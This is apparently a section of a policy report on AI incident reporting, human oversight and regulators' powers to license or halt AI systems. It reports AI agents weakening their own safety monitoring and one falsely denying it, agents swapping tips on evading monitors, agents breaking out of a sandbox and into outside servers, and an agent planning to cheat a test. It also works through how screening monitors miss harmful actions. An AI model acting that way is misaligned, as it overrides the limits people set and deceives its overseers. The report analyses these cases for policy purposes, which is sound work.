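The cases also show that the fourth category of the state laws is difficult to apply. On 20 October OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This denial looks like the deception the legislators had in mind. But the incident is reportable only if it also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. The company is the first to judge whether an incident meets this test, and if it decides not to report one, the state may never learn of it.

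A voluntary list also includes only what the company has found and decided to publish. In September 2026 the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The researchers could find this evidence because it was on a public website, but outsiders have no comparable way to find an incident that exists only in a company's logs.

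Such lists don't show which developer has the safest agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through its old runs. A company that never reviewed its old runs would have nothing to publish and would seem to have a better record.

### Compliance with SB 53 so far

Outsiders have publicly alleged at least twice that OpenAI broke SB 53, both times through the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 the group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was partly about whether the rules were clear. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company mainly has to follow a plan it chooses itself and be honest about it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing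 the state's laws.

The second allegation came in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a document has been published, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a company ran a promised test properly.

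California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena demands information and does not establish that anyone broke the law. Bonta's department says it is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, and he said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

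The investigation may depend on other laws, because SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, thinks the narrower scope was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

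The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly report on critical safety incidents, which should provide the first official figures. The definition of such an incident is so narrow that the Office of Emergency Services could truthfully report none for 2026. If there were a few, it would have to anonymise them, and it is hard to do that and still be informative when so few companies build frontier models.

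### Is disclosure a sensible first step?

Supporters of these laws don't present them as a complete system. In Carnegie's "trust but verify" report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the law should let developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute points out that compulsory transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings describes disclosure as the information infrastructure for later policy.

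Critics reply that the developer still assesses its own compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

That prediction has held up well, since the two known allegations came from a watchdog and reached the public through the press. But the same events also support disclosure. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments only because they were public, and before 2026 breaking such commitments was not illegal in California. Disclosure seems a worthwhile first step if a legislature then acts on what it learns. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases already show that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

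Whistleblowers are the main source for anything that leaves no public trace, and their protection varies by state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The Illinois law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer without such a role who found a breach in the logs would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

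### What aviation and medical devices teach about reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to a body that could suspend them. In 1976 the regulator handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

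NASA removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and sends alerts. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, most about events in which nobody was hurt.

The state AI laws do nearly the opposite, because three of their four categories apply only after harm has occurred. American rules on medical devices show that compulsory reporting can also cover near misses. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Under a similar test, OpenAI would have had to consider what could happen the next time an agent broke into a health agency's server, and it might well have had to file a report.

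Medical devices also show how reports go missing. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than one in a hundred device problems to the FDA. A nurse may not suspect the device, may fear blame, or may be too busy to fill in a form that never seems to lead to anything. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but the FDA allowed some manufacturers to file summaries that did not appear in its public database. In 2016 that database listed 84 injuries and malfunctions from surgical staplers, while the company summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The FDA ended the practice in 2019, after journalists revealed it.

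AI developers have similar reasons to report little. They may not notice an incident among billions of runs, and a company that reports one can expect bad publicity and perhaps a subpoena. A legislature could require developers to search their logs at set intervals for defined events, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and could waive penalties for near misses that they report promptly. The waiver should be narrower than the one for pilots, because a company that earns billions from a model has more reason than a pilot to take a risk and report it afterwards.

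Under the Illinois act, a report includes the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends looking at which tools an agent could use and at its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked. In another, the chain of thought showed an OpenAI agent planning to cheat in a test by skipping parts of it. An official with only a short and plain statement would know that the computer had failed or that the test score was wrong, but would have little evidence of why.

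## Human oversight while the system is running

Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Most audits, assessments and incident reports examine a system before or after it acts. For the job-screening agent, the overseers are the hospital group's recruiters, who see its ranking and choose whom to interview. EU law relies on them to catch the agent's mistakes, and researchers have run many experiments on how well people do this.

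### What EU law asks of the people in charge

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
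- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Halting an agent safely takes some thought. If a recruiter stops the job-screening agent while it is booking interviews, some candidates will have invitations and others will have heard nothing. A safe halt might mean that the agent finishes the message it is writing, sends nothing more, and gives the recruiter a list of what it has done.

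The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital group's own duties as deployer. The group must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent, and it must suspend the agent, even without a regulator's order, if it has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

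*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing the duty to counter automation bias mainly on the developer, because the bias also comes from the setting in which people work. A software firm can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital group using its software decides whether a recruiter has thirty seconds or ten minutes for each application. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce, because a court can check whether the warning appeared more easily than whether the recruiter was aware of her own bias.

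Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

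The SCHUFA judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign off each result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The court reasoned that otherwise the woman could not get a proper explanation, because the agency would not owe her one and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

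The same reasoning would probably cover the job-screening agent if recruiters nearly always interviewed the people at the top of its list. Employers can avoid New York City's hiring law by how they describe their process, whereas the CJEU looked at what lenders did with the score. The court did not say how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as human.

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, gives a British example of the same problem. From 2017, police in Durham used a tool that rated how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers still made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that deployers oversee a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its advice.

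### Approving, watching and sampling

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The hospital group could have a recruiter approve each of the agent's actions, such as sending a rejection, before it takes effect. Nothing would go out unseen, but this is slow. If the recruiter has to read the whole application to judge the agent's draft, the agent saves little work.

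A recruiter could instead watch the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong, much as a pilot monitors an autopilot. The agent can then work at full speed, but the recruiter has to notice a problem in time. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in an unusual case. The system may not detect that the case is unusual, or its developer may not have built in a way for it to alert a person.

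The hospital group could also set limits in advance and review a sample of the agent's work later. It might let the agent score applications and book interviews, but give it no means of sending a rejection or searching social media. Such limits work however fast the agent acts, but only against actions that someone foresaw. Reviewing a sample helps the applicants whose cases are reviewed only if the hospital group can still reverse what the agent did.

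In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the choice should depend on how much harm an action could do, how uncertain its effects are, how easily people can undo it, and how likely they are to notice a failure. By this test, sampling is enough for interview bookings, because a recruiter can cancel them. A person should approve each rejection, since a rejected nurse may take another job and the hospital group may never learn that the rejection was wrong.

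DeBardeleben's paper opens with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent had taken over several days. At thirty seconds each, a person would have needed 147 hours just to read them. OpenAI was relying on a sealed test environment to limit the agent, but the agent found a way out.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

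Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so the experiment is better evidence of how far a trusted system can mislead experts than of how often this happens.

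People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one randomly chosen group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

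*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of decisions. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

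When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources for themselves, so the most persuasive errors may simply have come with the most persuasive sources. Still, developers often add citations so that users can check an answer, and in this study the citations sometimes made a wrong answer more convincing.

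Other experiments have had better results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Across 5,264 readings with AI, they replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 9.1 per cent and became less accurate in 0.6 per cent. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so about one in ten of its errors led to such harm. A later version that made more errors would probably cause more harm.

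AI advice can also do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assessments made with AI, they changed their answer to match the AI's, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they occurred.

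Doctors do better on average with a language model than without one on several measures of diagnosis, according to 2026 reviews summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). However, the effects vary widely, and studies with good results are more likely to be published. Everyday practice may also be safer than these experiments suggest. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments.

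These averages are weaker evidence for human oversight than they appear, because much of the gain comes from people fixing their own mistakes after seeing the AI's answer, whereas oversight depends on people catching the AI's mistakes. The doctors in the dermatology study also wrote down their own answers before they saw the AI's, an advantage that many overseers lack. For example, a recruiter who opens a ranked list of candidates has no earlier opinion to compare it with.

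Two experiments from 2025 are closer to the hospital group's situation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose each group at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, and they followed discriminatory AI advice as readily as fair advice. Someone looking at one pair of applicants can't easily see discrimination, because each choice may look reasonable on its own.

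Overseers may also get worse with time. In another 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so this does not prove that AI eroded the doctors' skill. But if it did, the hospital group should worry that recruiters who have seen only ranked lists for two years would struggle to notice a bad ranking, or to take over if someone had to stop the agent.

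### How oversight rules can excuse a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a scholar of technology policy, draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argues that all of them rely on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

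Green also argues that if people can't catch the errors, an oversight rule makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, because a human appears to be in charge. An agency can then buy a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to intervene.

Human discretion can also add unfairness, and a rule that protects a judge's discretion leaves that unfairness in place. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

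Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system, before the system can harm anyone.

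Green's proposal would be harder to apply to the job-screening agent. He wrote about governments, and a private hospital group has no electorate to approve its software. The evidence would also go out of date quickly, since recruiters who were good at catching one model's errors might miss the next model's. Green's case is strongest against relying on oversight alone. In the dermatology study, doctors who had been right at first kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong, and a legislature that dropped human review would lose that protection. His demand for evidence is still sensible, but policymakers have been slow to take it up. Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI, including the White House's national framework.

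After studying several well-known accidents with automated systems, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) to describe how a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Shifting blame in this way protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

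One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also found that Uber had not properly monitored its operators or guarded against complacency. The company had cut the crew in each car from two to one and turned off the car's original emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a car drive itself correctly for hours, which few people can do well.

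Article 26 offers some protection against this, because a deployer that gave its overseers too little training, authority or support would itself be in breach. The recruiter may still be the easiest person to blame, and an employer can discipline a recruiter long before any court decides who is liable for compensation.

### The arithmetic of reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Reviewers check every action for 30 seconds, and flag 80 per cent of the harmful actions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They catch 8 of the 10 harmful actions and raise about 500 false alarms. The work takes about 83 hours a day, so the company needs twelve people who each review for seven hours a day.

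Only about one flag in 63 is real. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, h the share of harmful actions that reviewers flag, and f the share of harmless actions that they flag, then the share of flags that are real is:

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.001, h = 0.8 and f = 0.05, this comes to 1.6 per cent. Reviewers who flagged every harmful action would raise it only to 2 per cent, because harmless actions are much more common. Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 7.4 per cent. Investigating each of the original 508 flags for five minutes would take another 42 hours.

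The assumed 80 per cent is probably too high as well, because only one action in a thousand here is harmful and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when only one image in a hundred did.

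A company can reduce the work by choosing what people review. The table compares four methods, assuming reviewers are equally accurate in all of them and earn $40 an hour.

| Method | Actions people check each day | Hours | Daily pay | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 83 | $3,333 | 8 | 500 |
| Random sample of 2% | 200 | 1.7 | $67 | 0.16 | 10 |
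| The riskiest 5%, containing 7 harmful actions | 500 | 4.2 | $167 | 5.6 | 25 |
| Automated screening first | 209 | 1.7 | $70 | 7.2 | 10 |

Random sampling is useful for measuring how often the agent takes harmful actions, though it catches almost none of them on any given day. Over thirty days, reviewers would find about five, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. If a new model made harmful actions ten times as common, reviewers would find one or two a day instead of about one a week, and would soon realise that something had changed.

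Under risk-based routing, people review the actions that could do the most damage or are hardest to undo, such as rejections and deletions. The figures depend on good rules for choosing these actions. The other three harmful actions go through without human review because the rules class them as minor. The rules also need revising whenever the agent gets a new tool.

In automated screening, another AI system checks all 10,000 actions and passes the suspicious ones to people. In the table, this system is assumed to flag 90 per cent of harmful actions and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Under these assumptions, reviewers catch nearly as many harmful actions as before in a fiftieth of the time, but the company must also pay for the screening system and the computing it uses.

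The screening system could fail without anyone noticing. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may have the same blind spots. Suppose it flags only five of the ten harmful actions. The reviewers then catch four, but they still receive about 205 actions a day instead of 209, so their workload hardly changes. They could also check a random 200 of the actions that the system let through, but they would find a harmful one only about every twelve days. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. That is a reason to use a different model for screening. The agent should also have no access to the screening system's settings, because OpenAI has already found agents weakening their own monitoring.

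The methods work better together. If people checked the riskiest 500 actions, a screening system covered the rest, and reviewers sampled 200 of those it passed, the work would take about seven and a half hours a day. On the same assumptions, the combination would catch nearly eight of the ten harmful actions, about as many as the twelve people who read everything. About two would still get through each day, so the company also needs limits on what any single action can do.

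### Designing and testing oversight as a system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as something an organisation has to design, with people, tools and authority that fit together. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they divide the work into layers. In the hospital group, a recruiter would correct single rankings in real time, an analyst would study hundreds of rankings together, and a compliance officer would check that the group was meeting its legal duties. The analyst might notice that the agent marks down people who have been ill, which a recruiter looking at one rejected nurse can't see. This helps only if the analyst has a way to get the agent corrected.

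Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice the important parts of it, and interpret it correctly. Overseers also need the authority and skill to intervene, and intervening must be practical at the time. Oversight can fail at any of these points. The EDPS notes that when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. A recruiter may have formal authority to intervene but avoid using it because her manager counts how many applications she clears in an hour.

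The researchers turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for the hiring case revealed that two people shared the job of overseer and each might leave the work to the other. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches carries the same risk unless the two people work separately. The trials showed that organisations can use the template, but did not measure whether it prevents errors. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible when many agents interact.

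*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it at the right moment.

Airports already test their baggage screeners as they work. Their X-ray machines can insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real luggage, which shows how many the screeners catch and keeps them alert. The hospital group could similarly add 50 fictitious applications to the recruiters' queue, each from a strong nurse whom the agent had unfairly marked down. If the recruiters overruled the agent on 40 of them, their detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The group could use ordinary applications in the same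 queue to measure how often the recruiters overruled the agent for no good reason.

Article 14 doesn't require such a test, but it would be good evidence that people can oversee the agent effectively. The hospital group would need to run the test under normal time pressure and repeat it after each new model, because the errors would change. It should decide beforehand what result would be too low. If the recruiters rescued only 15 of the 50, the hospital group could give them more time, have them score some applications before seeing the ranking, or stop letting the agent reject applications.

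## Regulators' power to license, inspect and stop a system

The hospital group's recruiters can switch off the job-screening agent if they realise it is treating applicants unfairly. If they don't realise, or their managers want to keep it running, someone outside the group needs the power to stop it. Auditors don't have that power. An Illinois auditor can write a damning report about a frontier developer, and the developer can carry on as before. A standing regulator, a public body that continuously supervises an industry, can refuse to license a system, inspect it without notice, and order it stopped before anyone has proved a case in court. Regulators already have some of these powers over driverless cars, which are autonomous AI systems that can kill people.

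### How California stopped Cruise

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless testing and for commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV got the company to halve its San Francisco fleet while officials investigated.

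On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the whole video but never mentioned the dragging aloud.

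The DMV immediately suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in the rest of the country, although no other state had ordered it to.

The DMV could act within 22 days of the accident because Cruise needed a permit to operate. California's attorney general, who is investigating the Hugging Face hack, has no permit to suspend and began with a subpoena. The permit was also worth far more to Cruise than any fine. The commission later fined the company $112,500, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business. The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless taxis could return. The taxis never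 returned, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

But the DMV depended on Cruise to tell it what had happened. A regulator of AI models would often depend on developers even more, because bystanders can't see a failure inside a company's own computers.

California still uses the permit system, and Waymo runs a large commercial service under it. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes. Officials can use this power more readily than they can suspend a permit because it is much narrower.

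### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it. The safety principles used in that test must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for taking over, the vehicle also needs a licensed operator.

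Under the act's rules on "in-use regulation", the government must keep monitoring authorised vehicles and publish yearly reports on how they perform. Officials can demand information, interview staff and, with a warrant, enter a company's premises. If they find a problem, they can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and senior managers can face prosecution if they withhold safety information or give false information. Separate inspectors investigate accidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

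These powers are largely untested. The government expects the full system to begin in the second half of 2027, though it brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis to spring 2026. Unlike regulators of frontier models, the act's regulator has a standard that officials can check against experience. Researchers can compare injuries per million miles for driverless cars and human drivers, but they have no similar figure for the chance that a model will escape control.

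### What the EU can do to an agent or a model

From December 2027 a national market surveillance authority will oversee the job-screening agent. EU product law lets these authorities inspect a company's premises unannounced. Under the AI Act they can also demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed. If the agent presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can order the software firm to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

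The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. Officials can first request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert.

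The Commission can then require the developer to comply or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, a hundred times the figure for a repeated violation in Illinois before converting currencies. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

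A developer can release a model in the EU without a licence. It must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model passes the threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The act's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall apply to models on the market. They do not clearly allow officials to stop a training run or a company's use of an unreleased model for its own research. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing internal work of that kind.

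### What American officials can do now

The Illinois disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence in the three state frontier AI laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid a fee. The developer must renew the statement at least once a year.

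The emergency management agency has no grounds for refusing a developer whose paperwork is complete, however dangerous its model, so the rule falls short of a licence. The act also gives the agency no power to suspend. If a developer fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, the agency can hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The rule does at least produce a public list of large frontier developers.

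Federal officials test some frontier models, but only by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what result, if any, would lead officials to ask a company to hold a model back.

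| Regime | Permission before starting | Access to information | Power to halt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless cars | Yes, from two agencies | Crash reports and other data from the company | Suspend or revoke permits | In force |
| Britain, driverless cars | Yes | Information demands, interviews, entry with a warrant | Suspend or withdraw authorisation | Full system due in late 2027 |
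| EU, general-purpose models | No | Documents, the model and its source code | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force since August 2026 |
| Illinois, frontier models | No, only a filing and a fee | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk, redacted audits | None in the act; fines only | Filing duty starts 1 January 2027 |

### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US government to have much stronger powers and outlines principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He still regards a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

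*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to keep officials from making arbitrary decisions in secret.

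Developers would also have to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety work. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, and a much stronger new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.

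*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days for each model to help build its successor, while a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves only 30 to 60. The longer wait would give evaluators more time to find problems before the model is used this way.

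The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to define that phrase. A developer could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, as it could with "substantial modification" in the AI Act. The law would therefore need to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

### Evaluators inside the company

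The evaluators in Amodei's plan would work inside the company. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to the idea by September. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

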